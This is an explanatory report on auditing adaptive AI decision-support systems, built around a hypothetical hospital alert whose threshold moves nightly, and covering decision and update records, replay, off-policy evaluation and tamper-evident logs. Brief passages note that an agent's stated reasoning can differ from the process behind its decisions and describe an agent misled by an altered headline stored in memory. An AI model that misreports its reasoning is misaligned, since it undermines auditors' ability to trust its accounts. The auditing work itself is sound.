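# Keeping adaptive AI decision-support systems auditable and accountable inside organisations

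## What is an adaptive decision-support system, and why is it hard to hold to account?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision with that person. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, banks use them to rank loan applications, and employers use them to sort candidates. Many of them apply the same rule to every case until somebody installs a new version. An adaptive system changes its rule for turning inputs into recommendations while it is in use, sometimes every night and sometimes after every case. There is usually a good reason for this, because patients, customers and working practices change and a fixed rule slowly becomes outdated. But it makes it harder for an organisation to establish afterwards what the system recommended in a given case, why, and who should answer for it.

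Decision-support systems differ in how much they influence decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, used an international scale in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Software at the lowest level informs clinical management, software at the middle level drives it, and software at the highest level treats or diagnoses. These levels are combined with the seriousness of the patient's condition to give four risk classes. An alert that sends a nurse to a critically ill patient would probably count as driving management, which puts it in the second-highest class. The nurse still decides what to do at the bedside, but she might not have gone there without the alert.

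A hypothetical hospital ward uses such an alert. Software turns each patient's vital signs into a risk score between 0 and 1 for deterioration, and pages a nurse when the score reaches a threshold. Every night, a program recalibrates the alert on recent data and moves the threshold to limit the number of alerts. On Monday the threshold is 0.30, and a patient with a score of 0.33 triggers an alert. By Thursday the threshold is 0.36, so the same vital signs, which still give a score of 0.33, don't trigger one. If the patient collapses on Thursday night, the family and the hospital's safety committee will want to know why no nurse came.

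### How systems adapt

The FDA paper calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. In the learning stage, the software works out a change from new data, and in the updating stage, the changed version goes into use. The same input can therefore give different outputs before and after an update. Systems differ greatly in how much they change with each update.

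Moving a threshold is the smallest change, since it alters only the cut-off for acting on a risk score and not the model that computes it, but the effects can be large. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that predicts deterioration within twelve hours and at first had a fixed threshold of 0.72. In one test, only 621 of 160,748 stretches of patient time reached that level, and the system caught 4.3 per cent of the stretches it should have flagged. In the cohort that the paper reports, a threshold of 0.153 caught 35.2 per cent, and about 28 per cent of the flags were correct. Catching 90 per cent would have meant roughly twelve alerts for each true one, before repeated alerts about the same episode were grouped. Setting a threshold therefore means choosing how many missed patients to accept to keep the workload manageable.

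People often make that choice by hand. In the cancer service that *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes, clinical teams debated the thresholds at length and revisited them many times after launch. Pain is normal on the day after surgery, so when managers saw that it was causing a high alert rate, the teams changed the rules to stop certain answers from setting off an alert in the first days. On the invented ward, a program changes the thresholds unattended. The evidence that adaptive thresholds help is modest. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* reports a simulation of six such strategies on data from past ward patients. Single strategies improved overall alarm performance minimally or impaired it, and combinations did best.

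Recalibration goes further and corrects the score itself. A model is well calibrated if, of the patients it scores at 0.30, about 30 per cent go on to deteriorate. When that stops being true, one or two numbers can shift or stretch all the scores at once:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). If b is positive, recalibration changes the level and spread of the risks but keeps patients in the same order. It can have exactly the same effect on alerts as a new threshold. On the ward, setting a to −0.27 and b to 1 would lower a score of 0.33 to 0.27 and prevent an alert at the old threshold of 0.30, just as raising the threshold to 0.36 would. Someone who has only the list of alerts cannot tell which change was made.

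Retraining re-estimates the whole model, so it can also change how patients rank by risk. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared recalibration with retraining on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Using data from 2010 to 2015, they updated the model every quarter. Recalibration changed one or two parameters each time, and retraining changed fifteen. The average squared error, where lower is better, was 0.118 without updates, 0.113 with recalibration and 0.118 with retraining. Each quarter had only about 60 deaths, which is little data for estimating fifteen parameters. With two years of data per update, the strategies performed equally well. Updating more of a system therefore does not necessarily improve its predictions, and with small local datasets it may well make them worse.

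A model that learns online updates as new cases arrive, so there is no separate release for each change. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) places such models at one end of a range, with models that are never updated at the other. In between, EuroSCORE, a heart-surgery risk model, got its second version after some 13 years, while QRISK, which predicts cardiovascular disease, is updated yearly. A fully dynamic model can give two patients with the same characteristics different risk estimates because they came on different days, and each version can be tested only on the next patient. Jenkins and colleagues favour such systems but concede that health care rarely uses them and that methods for validating them are lacking.

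Organisations that build on a large language model rented from a supplier face a different sort of change, which can occur even if nothing in their own system learns. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that the supplier can alter the model's weights, safety policies or serving infrastructure while the address that customers call stays the same. In the paper's own trial, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, but this is weak evidence because the same prompt gave varying results from run to run anyway. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes a firmer case, in which Google began sending requests for one of its Gemini models to that model's successor, under the old name, in October 2026 and documented the switch.

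The organisation itself can also change such a system by editing the standing instructions (the prompt) or the documents that the model consults before it answers. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a prompt as a specification of behaviour, which a new model may interpret differently even if its wording is unchanged. One user's question may pass through several prompts in turn, for a safety check, a rewriting of the query and the answer itself. After a change of model, the organisation cannot assume that any of them still works as before.

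### Locked between releases

Much of the software that people describe as learning does not change between releases. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning, and Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that devices on the market are generally locked once authorised. Regulation is a large part of the reason. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use, and *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that Japan's also tends to approve locked versions. European Union rules are written for devices that stay as they were at certification, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* suggests that this may lead makers to freeze their models.

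The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the original device. The plan fixed in advance which modifications were allowed and how to test them. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the old one, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. That paper calls the device locked, but *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* would call it adaptive, because its definition includes scheduled updates. Whether a person released the version in use, and can say when, matters more than the label. All this evidence comes from regulated medical devices and does not extend to tools that a hospital or a bank builds for itself. A version number on an organisation's own software also proves little if the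 software runs on a rented language model.

### Accountability, auditability and control

In everyday use, "accountability" means little more than good conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, so that an observer can check for it. The actor must explain and justify its actions to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the judgement may have consequences for the actor. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

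Accountability under this definition requires more than transparency, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. It also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if the forum never imposes any. Otherwise, the actor is only keeping people informed. A hospital that posts each night's threshold on its intranet is transparent, but it becomes accountable when a safety committee can question the manager responsible about Thursday's threshold and act on the answer.

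People also give account mainly after the event, as both Bovens and the later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* stress. With a locked model, the delay does little harm because the same model can still be examined. On the ward, the model may go through ten nightly updates between the missed alert and the committee's first meeting.

At that point, the committee needs an auditable system. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. They separate it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is making its workings understandable to people. An auditor can therefore examine a model whose inner workings nobody can explain, provided that the data, logs and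 documents exist. The ward's threshold rule is easy to explain, but nobody can audit why it raised no alert on Thursday if the hospital did not keep a record of the threshold used that day.

Grote, Parker and Crowston distinguish two senses of "control" in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*. A person has control over a system when she understands what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. An organisation has control over its staff when it steers their behaviour towards its goals, and holding them accountable is one of its main tools for doing so. The ward nurse has almost no control over the alert, because she did not see the threshold move and cannot predict where it will be tomorrow. But the hospital has considerable control over her, for instance through a rule that she must attend whenever the pager sounds. Grote and colleagues use this gap to develop a theory that people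 should be held accountable only for what they can control.

### Three assumptions that adaptation breaks

An ordinary audit takes for granted that the thing it examined is still the thing in use. Suppose an auditor measured on Monday what share of deteriorating patients the ward alert catches. By Thursday that figure describes a rule the ward no longer applies. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, offers a simple measure of the gap between two versions:

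D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

This is the probability that version t and version t+1 choose different outcomes for the same case x. If the scores have not changed, D on the ward is the share of patients with scores from 0.30 up to just under 0.36. A value above zero means that the system now treats some patients differently, not that the update was bad. Those patients' cases are the ones to inspect.

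Facchini measured how an audit of rented models ages. In September 2025, four language models screened the same startup pitch thousands of times, with only the founder's name and university varying. A year later, only one of the four was still available under the same name and by the same route. Its overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005 for nine effects tested jointly), although no single effect passed the strict correction for multiple tests, and the cause could not be determined from the outputs. Every model favoured founders from elite universities at every date. An old audit may therefore still give the correct direction of a bias after its estimate of the size has become inaccurate.

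Jenkins and colleagues suggest getting round this problem by validating the updating system as a whole rather than each version it produces. That would suit a regulator who asks whether the ward alert is safe in general, but it would not help the safety committee, which has to explain one patient's case on a particular night.

Auditors also look for the person who made a decision, but no one chose Thursday's threshold of 0.36. A developer wrote the updating procedure, a manager set the limit on alerts, and recent patients supplied the data. Because the program moves the threshold to hold down the number of alerts, a run of very sick patients earlier in the week could have pushed it up, in which case the missed alert depended on other patients. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible.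 Facchini adds that accountability normally presumes that whoever explains a system also controls when it changes, which is no longer true once a supplier controls the changes. Users also become contributors. Grote and colleagues describe AI as the first technology that is fundamentally reshaped by its own use, and this would be literally true on the ward if the nightly data included the nurses' responses.

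Finally, auditors judge advice by comparing it with what happened next, as though the advice had not affected the outcome. Say the nurse answers Monday's alert, treats the patient early and prevents the collapse. The data now show a high score followed by no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. Jenkins and colleagues cite earlier work on how models in use alter the data later used to evaluate them. With a locked model, the only result is a misleading evaluation. The ward's program may also count the prevented collapse as a false alarm when it updates, and give the next similar patient a lower score that same night.

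## What must be recorded to reconstruct a past recommendation?

To review Thursday's missed alert, the committee needs an audit trail, meaning time-ordered records from which a reviewer can reconstruct what the system recommended, how it had changed and what the staff did. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a simple test of whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, its output and any human intervention. They surveyed studies of software agents that use language models to trade shares, and none of the studies recorded everything the test requires.

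To reconstruct an adaptive system's past recommendation, an organisation needs a decision record for each recommendation and an update record for each change to the system.

### The decision record

On the invented ward, the entries for Monday and Thursday could look like this:

| Field | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Time of scoring | 14:10 | 21:40 |
| Inputs as received | breathing rate 24, pulse 112, systolic blood pressure 98, oxygen saturation 93%, temperature 38.1 °C, each with its times of measurement and arrival | the same values, with their own times |
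| Version in use | model 7, settings 101 | model 7, settings 104 |
| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Random seed | none (no random step) | none (no random step) |
| Output | score 0.33, alert | score 0.33, no alert |
| Shown to staff | page to the nurse at 14:10: "Bed 12, high risk" | nothing |
| Response and reason | nurse attended at 14:16 and called a doctor; "breathing faster than at noon" | none, as no alert went out |

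The committee needs Thursday's entry, which a log of alerts would not contain. The software therefore has to write a record each time it scores a patient, whether or not it issues an alert.

The record should include a copy of the inputs the software received, not just a link to the patient's chart. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three intensive-care doctors reviewed 72 cases in which a clinical agent had predicted whether the patient would survive. In eight of them, a formatting error had stripped the numbers from laboratory results before they reached the agent. A link to the laboratory system would have shown a reviewer values that the agent never received. The record should also give the time each input was measured and the time it reached the software. A blood sample taken at 21:00 cannot have influenced a score at 21:40 if the laboratory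 returned the result at 22:15.

A version number is useful only if the hospital has kept that version's model, calibration values, threshold and code for preparing the readings. The random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws, so the same seed reproduces the same draws. The ward alert makes no random draws, but the seed field is still worth filling in with "none", because a blank could mean that the software failed to save the seed.

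The record should show what the nurse saw as well as what the software computed, because a page can arrive late or leave out the score, and she can answer only for what reached her. The reason for her decision should be recorded during the shift. Brandes (2026) warns in *Record Sufficiency* that readers cannot know whether a reason added afterwards was the real one.

Logs for agents built on language models need more fields, because these agents fetch documents, call other programs and keep notes between tasks. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives an altered headline on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It reads that belief again before buying shares on days 3 and 5. A reviewer can trace the day-5 order to the headline only if the log also shows what entered the agent's memory and when the agent read it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus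 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has developers build the logging of inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and has the organisations that deploy the agent configure and protect the logs.

An agent's written reasoning belongs in the record, but as a claim to test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates observations, such as a tool's response, from the model's statement of what the response means. Ren and colleagues treat the agent's own account as the weakest grade of evidence, as an auditor treats a manager's assurances, because stated reasoning can differ from the process behind a decision. Studies of trading agents nevertheless record this reasoning most often, and least often record whether the agent decides the same way when it gets identical inputs again.

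### The update record

Between Monday afternoon and Thursday evening, the ward's program ran three times. It left these entries:

| Field | Monday night | Tuesday night | Wednesday night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, previous and new | 101, 102 | 102, 103 | 103, 104 |
| Threshold, previous and new | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.36 |
| Data used | stored copy of the last seven days' scores and outcomes | the same, one day later | the same, two days later |
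| Alerts a day on those data, previous and new threshold | 23, 20 | 26, 20 | 21, 20 |
| Known deteriorations caught, previous and new threshold | 33, 31 of 44 | 32, 29 of 46 | 29, 28 of 46 |
| Rule or approval | automatic, under the limit of 20 alerts a day that a named manager approved in March | the same | the same |

Recording the previous version lets a reviewer trace the changes from settings 104 back to settings 101, and lets the hospital return to an earlier version. The test results show how many more patients each change caused the system to miss. The last row shows that nobody chose the value 0.36 directly, but a named person approved the rule that produced it.

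For a fixed model, recording the version is often enough. For systems that learn during a trial, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) says the trial team should index and save every update, the data behind it, and any change to code or software packages. The data are easy to overlook. Without a stored copy, a reviewer can see that the threshold moved on Tuesday night but cannot check whether the rule should have moved it to 0.35.

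### Replaying Monday and Thursday

Replay means running the stored version on the stored inputs to see whether it gives the recorded output. With settings 101, Monday's readings give a score of 0.33, which is above the threshold of 0.30, so the system issues an alert. Thursday's readings also give 0.33, but settings 104 have a threshold of 0.36, so the system issues no alert. Both results match the records.

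The committee can then rerun each day's readings under the other day's settings. Thursday's readings produce an alert under settings 101, and Monday's readings produce none under settings 104, so the alert stopped because the settings changed, not because the patient's condition did. The score stayed at 0.33 throughout, which rules out the recalibration that would have lowered it to 0.27 and also stopped the alert. Finally, the committee can replay the updates. If the program, run again on the stored data, produces the same thresholds of 0.32, 0.35 and 0.36, it worked as designed, and the extra alerts for other patients that week pushed the threshold up.

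Replay is easiest where people wrote the logic and can read it. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) traces how software selected one genetic variant from a set of 5.6 million. The software checks a list of rules in order and applies the first that fits. In a condensed trace of that case, thirteen rules do not fit and the fourteenth selects the variant, so a reader can see which rule was responsible. The last step of the ward alert, a comparison with a threshold, is just as readable. The model that produces the score may not be, in which case replay can confirm the score of 0.33 but cannot explain it.

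A bad decision can also be replayed successfully. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that many logs hold enough information to repeat a decision but too little to judge, for example, whether the right data were available and whether the model suited the purpose. Its scheme has six groups of fields, including indicators of decision quality and a record of human overrides. On the ward, the replay shows that the alert followed its rule on Thursday. To judge the rule, the committee needs the test results in the update records and the reasons for the limit of 20 alerts.

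### What defeats replay

Source data can change after a recommendation is made. Suppose a nurse notices on Friday that Thursday's breathing rate was a typing error and corrects the chart from 24 to 14. A replay from the live chart would then give a lower score, and the committee would wrongly conclude that no version of the alert would have fired. The decision record should keep the 24, and the correction should be a new entry with its own timestamp.

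Some inputs, such as hours of continuous heart signals, may be too large to copy into every record. The hospital can instead store a reference to the data and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data. If the data has changed since, its hash will no longer match the stored one. The reviewer will then know that a replay would be unreliable, but cannot recover the old values from the hash.

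Randomness is a separate problem, because even a faithful replay can give a different answer. Bao and colleagues put the same treatment questions to their model again with the patients' data unchanged. The probability behind a positive decision moved by 0.012 on average, and 73 of 3,875 positive decisions crossed the cut-off of 0.50. That is under 2 per cent, but a disputed case may well be close to the cut-off. Recording the random seed makes draws by the organisation's own program reproducible, but does little for a model that runs on a supplier's machines. For such a model, the reviewer can run the case many times and report how often the recorded answer comes back, since a single mismatch proves little.

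An organisation may also be unable to rerun a supplier's model, because suppliers change or withdraw their models, as Facchini's repeated audit showed. It can send the old request to a successor model, but the answer is evidence only about the successor.

The organisation can still keep its own side of the exchange. It can record the complete request, including the standing instructions, retrieved documents and settings, along with the complete answer, the time, and the model name that the service returned. Information about what happened in between has to come from the supplier. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes attaching a "route receipt" to each answer. The receipt would show which version or route served the answer, how much computing effort went into it, whether tools or a fallback were involved, and which of these facts the supplier has withheld. At present, customers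 often get no such account. Even with a receipt, they would have to trust that the supplier's information was accurate. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months earlier than their suppliers had stated.

A record can still be good if the decision cannot be replayed. Brandes requires that a reader be able to derive the decision again or see exactly why that is impossible. A note such as "The supplier withdrew this model on 1 October; request and answer kept in full" would satisfy the second condition.

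### Why random choices need their probabilities

Designers make some adaptive systems choose at random now and then, because a system that always takes the option that has looked best so far never learns how well the others would have worked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a service that decides whether to send users a notification. The service is more likely to send one when the estimated advantage of sending is larger, and a controller adjusts a cut-off to keep the number sent steady, much as the ward's program does with alerts.

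Suppose the ward adds a milder message that asks a nurse to recheck a borderline patient. The system sends it at random, with a probability that depends on the patient. Months later, the managers want to know how patients would have fared if the system had always sent the message. Answering this from old logs is called off-policy evaluation, which *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation* (2017) defines as assessing how well a strategy performs without applying it.

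The average outcome among prompted patients is not the answer, because the system prompted for some kinds of patient more readily than for others. The inverse-probability estimator corrects for this:

V = (1/n) × Σ (Aᵢ × Yᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the number of decisions. Aᵢ is 1 if the system sent a prompt in case i and 0 if it did not, Yᵢ is the outcome (1 for good, 0 for bad), and pᵢ is the probability that the system would send a prompt in that case. If pᵢ is 0.4, the system sends prompts for four in ten such patients on average, so each patient who gets one represents 2.5 patients. Averaged over the random draws, Aᵢ/pᵢ equals 1 for every kind of patient, so each kind counts as often as it occurs.

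Four decisions are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Case | Prompt sent? | Probability of a prompt | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 1 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| 2 | yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.4 | 1 | 1/0.4 = 2.50 |
| 4 | no | not needed here | not needed here | 0 |

The estimate for "always prompt" is (1.25 + 2.50)/4 = 0.94. The raw average among the three prompted cases is 2/3, or 0.67.

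The estimate of 0.94 is too unreliable to act on. Case 3 contributes two-thirds of it, so a bad outcome in that case would have lowered the estimate to 0.31. A good outcome in case 2 would have raised it to 1.44, which is impossible for a share of patients. The standard error, calculated from the four contributions, is about 0.6. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights (1.25 + 2 + 2.50) instead of by n, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, and it gives 0.65 on the same data. With thousands of decisions, the two versions would usually give similar estimates. Very small probabilities would still be a problem, because one case with a probability of 0.01 counts as a hundred cases.

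A simpler method needs no probabilities. *contextual* (2018), which describes a software package for testing such systems, explains how to keep only the logged cases in which the old system did what the new policy would have done. For "always prompt", this leaves the three prompted cases, with a raw average of 0.67. The package's name for this method is "replay", but it differs from the replay discussed above. The method gives a fair answer if the old system chose among its options with equal probability, which the ward's system did not do.

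The decision record has to include the probability that the system would send the prompt, after any cap or cut-off was applied. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* lists this probability among the data to store for every participant at every decision. Working it out afterwards is risky in a system that changes every night, because the same patient may have had a different probability the day before.

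The estimator also cannot evaluate options that the system never tries. The ward's main alert involves no randomness. On Thursday, a patient with a score of 0.33 had zero probability of triggering it, so Thursday's log contains no evidence of what an alert would have done for such patients. The hospital could compare them with Monday's patients with the same score, but the threshold moved because the ward had changed, and that change may also have made the two groups different.

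### Designs for keeping such records

Most current designs build on reviewability, an idea that Cobbe, Lee and Singh took from English administrative law in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). Under that law, courts mostly ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether the outcome was right. An organisation should therefore keep records of the whole process, from commissioning and model building to decision-making and later investigation. These would go back further than the ward's two kinds of record, to the meeting where managers set the limit of 20 alerts, and would show the committee whether anyone there had estimated how many patients the alert would miss. The paper does not explain how to build such records, but several designs from 2026 do.

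*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) concentrates on the history of the system. It notes that facts about a model's versions and approvals are often scattered across configuration files, test logs and email threads. It proposes a single chronological log of training runs, releases and changes of settings. The log also includes human decisions, such as approvals, waivers of a normal control and signed statements, each with an owner and a reason. Every entry carries a hash that links it to the one before, so that later edits can be detected. The paper demonstrates the design with a small open-source library and two invented incidents, one involving a bank's mortgage chatbot and the other a tool that drafts clinical notes, but it reports no trial with auditors. The library would make good update records, but its decision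 records are thin because it stores only hashes of each request and response and at most a short preview. Replaying an answer would require fuller logs kept elsewhere.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, April 2026) describes Cognitive Core, a system that produces the record as part of the computation. To handle a case such as a patient's appeal against an insurer's refusal to cover treatment, it divides the work into steps such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging the conclusion. When a language model picks the next step, the system writes the choice and the stated reason to its ledger before that step runs, so nobody has to reconstruct the sequence later from prompts and outputs. The model's stated reason is still open to the doubts that Ren and colleagues raise.

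Seck tested whether wrong decisions reached a human reviewer before they took effect. The paper reports that Cognitive Core decided 10 of 11 appeals correctly, compared with 6 and 5 for two systems built from prompts alone, but its case-by-case results add up to 9, 5 and 4. Both of Cognitive Core's errors went to a reviewer, as did five of its correct decisions. The comparison systems apparently had no way to refer a case to anyone, so their errors were bound to go unnoticed. The test provides little evidence about whether an auditor could reconstruct an appeal from the ledger.

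*Brain API* (2026) comes closer to testing the record itself, by checking which of six questions an auditor might ask can be answered from the record alone. All six could be answered from the "decision artifact" that its own system produces, but only two from the log of an ordinary access checker, which admits or rejects one request at a time. That log did not contain the rejected alternatives or the means to derive the decision again. The questions and the design come from the same paper, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The check on the decision is also narrow, because it confirms only that the system took the highest-ranked option that passed its policies, not whether the ranking was right.

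The November paper by Bao and colleagues reports the strongest test. Their agent, Decision2Care, makes a diagnosis by assigning probabilities to the possible answers to fixed questions. It takes the most probable action, and it orders a test if the probability reaches 0.5. At each step it logs the question, the patient's data at that point, the probability of every option and the rule it applied. The researchers ran it on 546 past emergency admissions at one US hospital, and it diagnosed an average of 86.5 per cent correctly over five runs. In one run, it gave 269 diagnoses with high confidence, and four of them were wrong. In each of those four cases, the logged confidence had jumped after a single imaging report, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. When the researchers removed that report and repeated the diagnosis, the agent got three of the four right.

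This is replay with one input changed, and it can locate the source of an error as well as confirm what happened. Outsiders also read some of the records. The three intensive-care doctors followed the agent's steps in the 72 survival predictions and judged in 196 of 216 reviews that it had left no essential information unread. However, all these cases were in the past, and the study did not compare the doctors' reviews with reviews made without the step-by-step record. The agent does not learn while in use, so the study tested decision records but not update records.

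None of these designs guarantees that the entries are true. Brandes made 164 faulty variants of three artificial records and ran them through a standard format check. The check caught every variant that lacked a required field but none of the others, and it accepted a record whose main fields were present but empty. Such checks also accept a false record if its format is correct. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from the European Union's public database in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content. According to a language model's coding, which Brandes checked, 18 of them had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule.

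### What the records cost

Decision records for a system like the ward alert need little storage. Scoring thirty patients every fifteen minutes produces 2,880 records a day, or about a million a year. At two kilobytes each, a year's records take up roughly two gigabytes. Images, long documents and continuous signals need far more space, as do nightly full copies of the model and its data.

Finding anything in a large log can be harder than storing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a log of every fragment of a model's output contains thousands of events and no clear point at which the system decided anything. Cobbe and colleagues add that an organisation can obscure a problem, deliberately or accidentally, by disclosing too much. They ask that records be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever will demand an account. By this standard, the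 ward would keep every score, threshold and response, but probably not every intermediate calculation, which a replay can reproduce.

Keeping enough data to replay a decision conflicts with privacy. A decision record with full inputs is a second copy of a patient's health data, and an update record may hold a week of data from the whole ward. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access. That protects patients, but once the hospital deletes the fuller records, nobody can replay the decision. A reasonable compromise is to keep full inputs for as long as complaints are likely, then reduce them to hashes and record in the log that this was done. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for distinguishing evidence that a policy withholds from evidence that the system never captured, since a reviewer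 would draw different conclusions from each.

The response field also turns an audit trail for software into a log of the nurse's work, because it records how fast she came, what she did and what reason she gave. Ojewale and colleagues say that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, but their design leaves the organisation to prevent it.

Surveillance could also make the records less accurate. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports a survey of 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Most of those who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation called the change positive, according to Brandes's summary. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories or falsified entries. The survey recruited people online, and most had five years' experience or less, so it cannot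 show how common this is. If managers on the ward ranked nurses by response time, a nurse might acknowledge a page in the corridor before seeing the patient. The record would then understate how long the patient waited, and the nightly program might learn from the wrong time.

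## How can anyone trust the records, and who gets to see them?

The safety committee's replay of Thursday night relies on records that the hospital or its supplier wrote and still stores, and either might gain from changing one. Suppose a manager opens Tuesday night's update record before the committee meets. It shows that the new threshold caught 29 of 46 known deteriorations, while the old one caught 32. The manager changes the 29 to 32, so the new threshold appears to work as well as the old one. Rerunning the test would expose the edit, unless the manager had also altered the stored data.

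### Detecting later edits

A hash, or fingerprint, of each record can make such edits visible. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a record of any length. Changing one digit in the record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another record with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the software hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

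hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Every hash therefore depends on all the earlier entries. The table shows the ward's three update records, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday night | threshold 0.30 to 0.32, catches 31 of 44 | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| Tuesday night | threshold 0.32 to 0.35, catches 29 of 46 (edited to 32) | 3ad7 | e602 |
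| Wednesday night | threshold 0.35 to 0.36, catches 28 of 46 | b94e | 571b |

If the manager changes only the figure, Tuesday's entry no longer matches its stored hash of 3ad7. A more careful manager would recompute the hashes for Tuesday and Wednesday in a fraction of a second, and the log would look consistent again. But if the hospital had sent Wednesday's hash, b94e, to an outside auditor on Thursday morning, the auditor would see that the altered log ends in 571b and know that somebody had changed it. With a hash from each night, the auditor could also tell that Tuesday's entry was the first one altered.

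A hash protects the records only once it has left the hospital. Staff can still rewrite anything the system has logged since the ward last sent one, so the ward should send a hash at least every night.

A chain is awkward for checking one entry among many. The ward writes about a million decision records a year, and to check one of them against the latest hash, an outsider would have to work through every later entry. In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each record, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. For four records:

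root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the hospital supplies the record, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The outsider hashes the record to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄, combines the result with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the final hash with the root the hospital lodged earlier. With four records, the proof needs two hashes besides the record itself, and each doubling of the log adds one. A log of about a million records (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. The hospital could prove to the family that Thursday's record is the one it originally logged, without showing them any other patient's data.

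### What a sealed log can leave out

A hash protects an entry only after the software computes it. If the software had logged a threshold of 0.30 while applying 0.36, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. An intact chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, because a record the software never wrote leaves no broken link.

Sequence numbers can reveal some missing records. If the program that scores patients numbers each score before sending it to the log, a lost record leaves a gap. If the log assigns the numbers instead, there is no gap, because it numbers only the records it receives. The ward also expects about 2,880 records a day, so a day with 2,700 needs an explanation.

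The hospital can also compare the log with systems that the alert software does not control. The paging system keeps its own list of messages, so checking it against the log would expose a page with no decision record, or a recorded alert that never reached a nurse. It would not reveal a missing record for 21:40 on Thursday, because no page went out then. The hospital could find that gap by checking the bedside monitor's own data, which would show that the patient was on the ward and due for a score.

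### Proofs about a secret rule

Suppliers often treat their models as trade secrets. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposes cryptographic tools that let an organisation show that it applied a rule without revealing the rule.

One of these is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The supplier publishes a hash of the rule before using it. If a court later orders the supplier to produce the rule, the supplier cannot substitute a different one, because its hash would not match the published one. The supplier must add a long random number to the rule before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could discover the ward's threshold by hashing all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and looking for a match.

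A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier prove a statement about what is in the envelope without opening it. For Thursday, the supplier might prove that the committed model and threshold, applied to the patient's readings, give no alert. The supplier's software turns the calculation into equations and commits to the intermediate values. The checker's software then tests combinations of these equations at random points, where a false result has a negligible chance of passing. The checker learns that the statement is true, but nothing else about the model.

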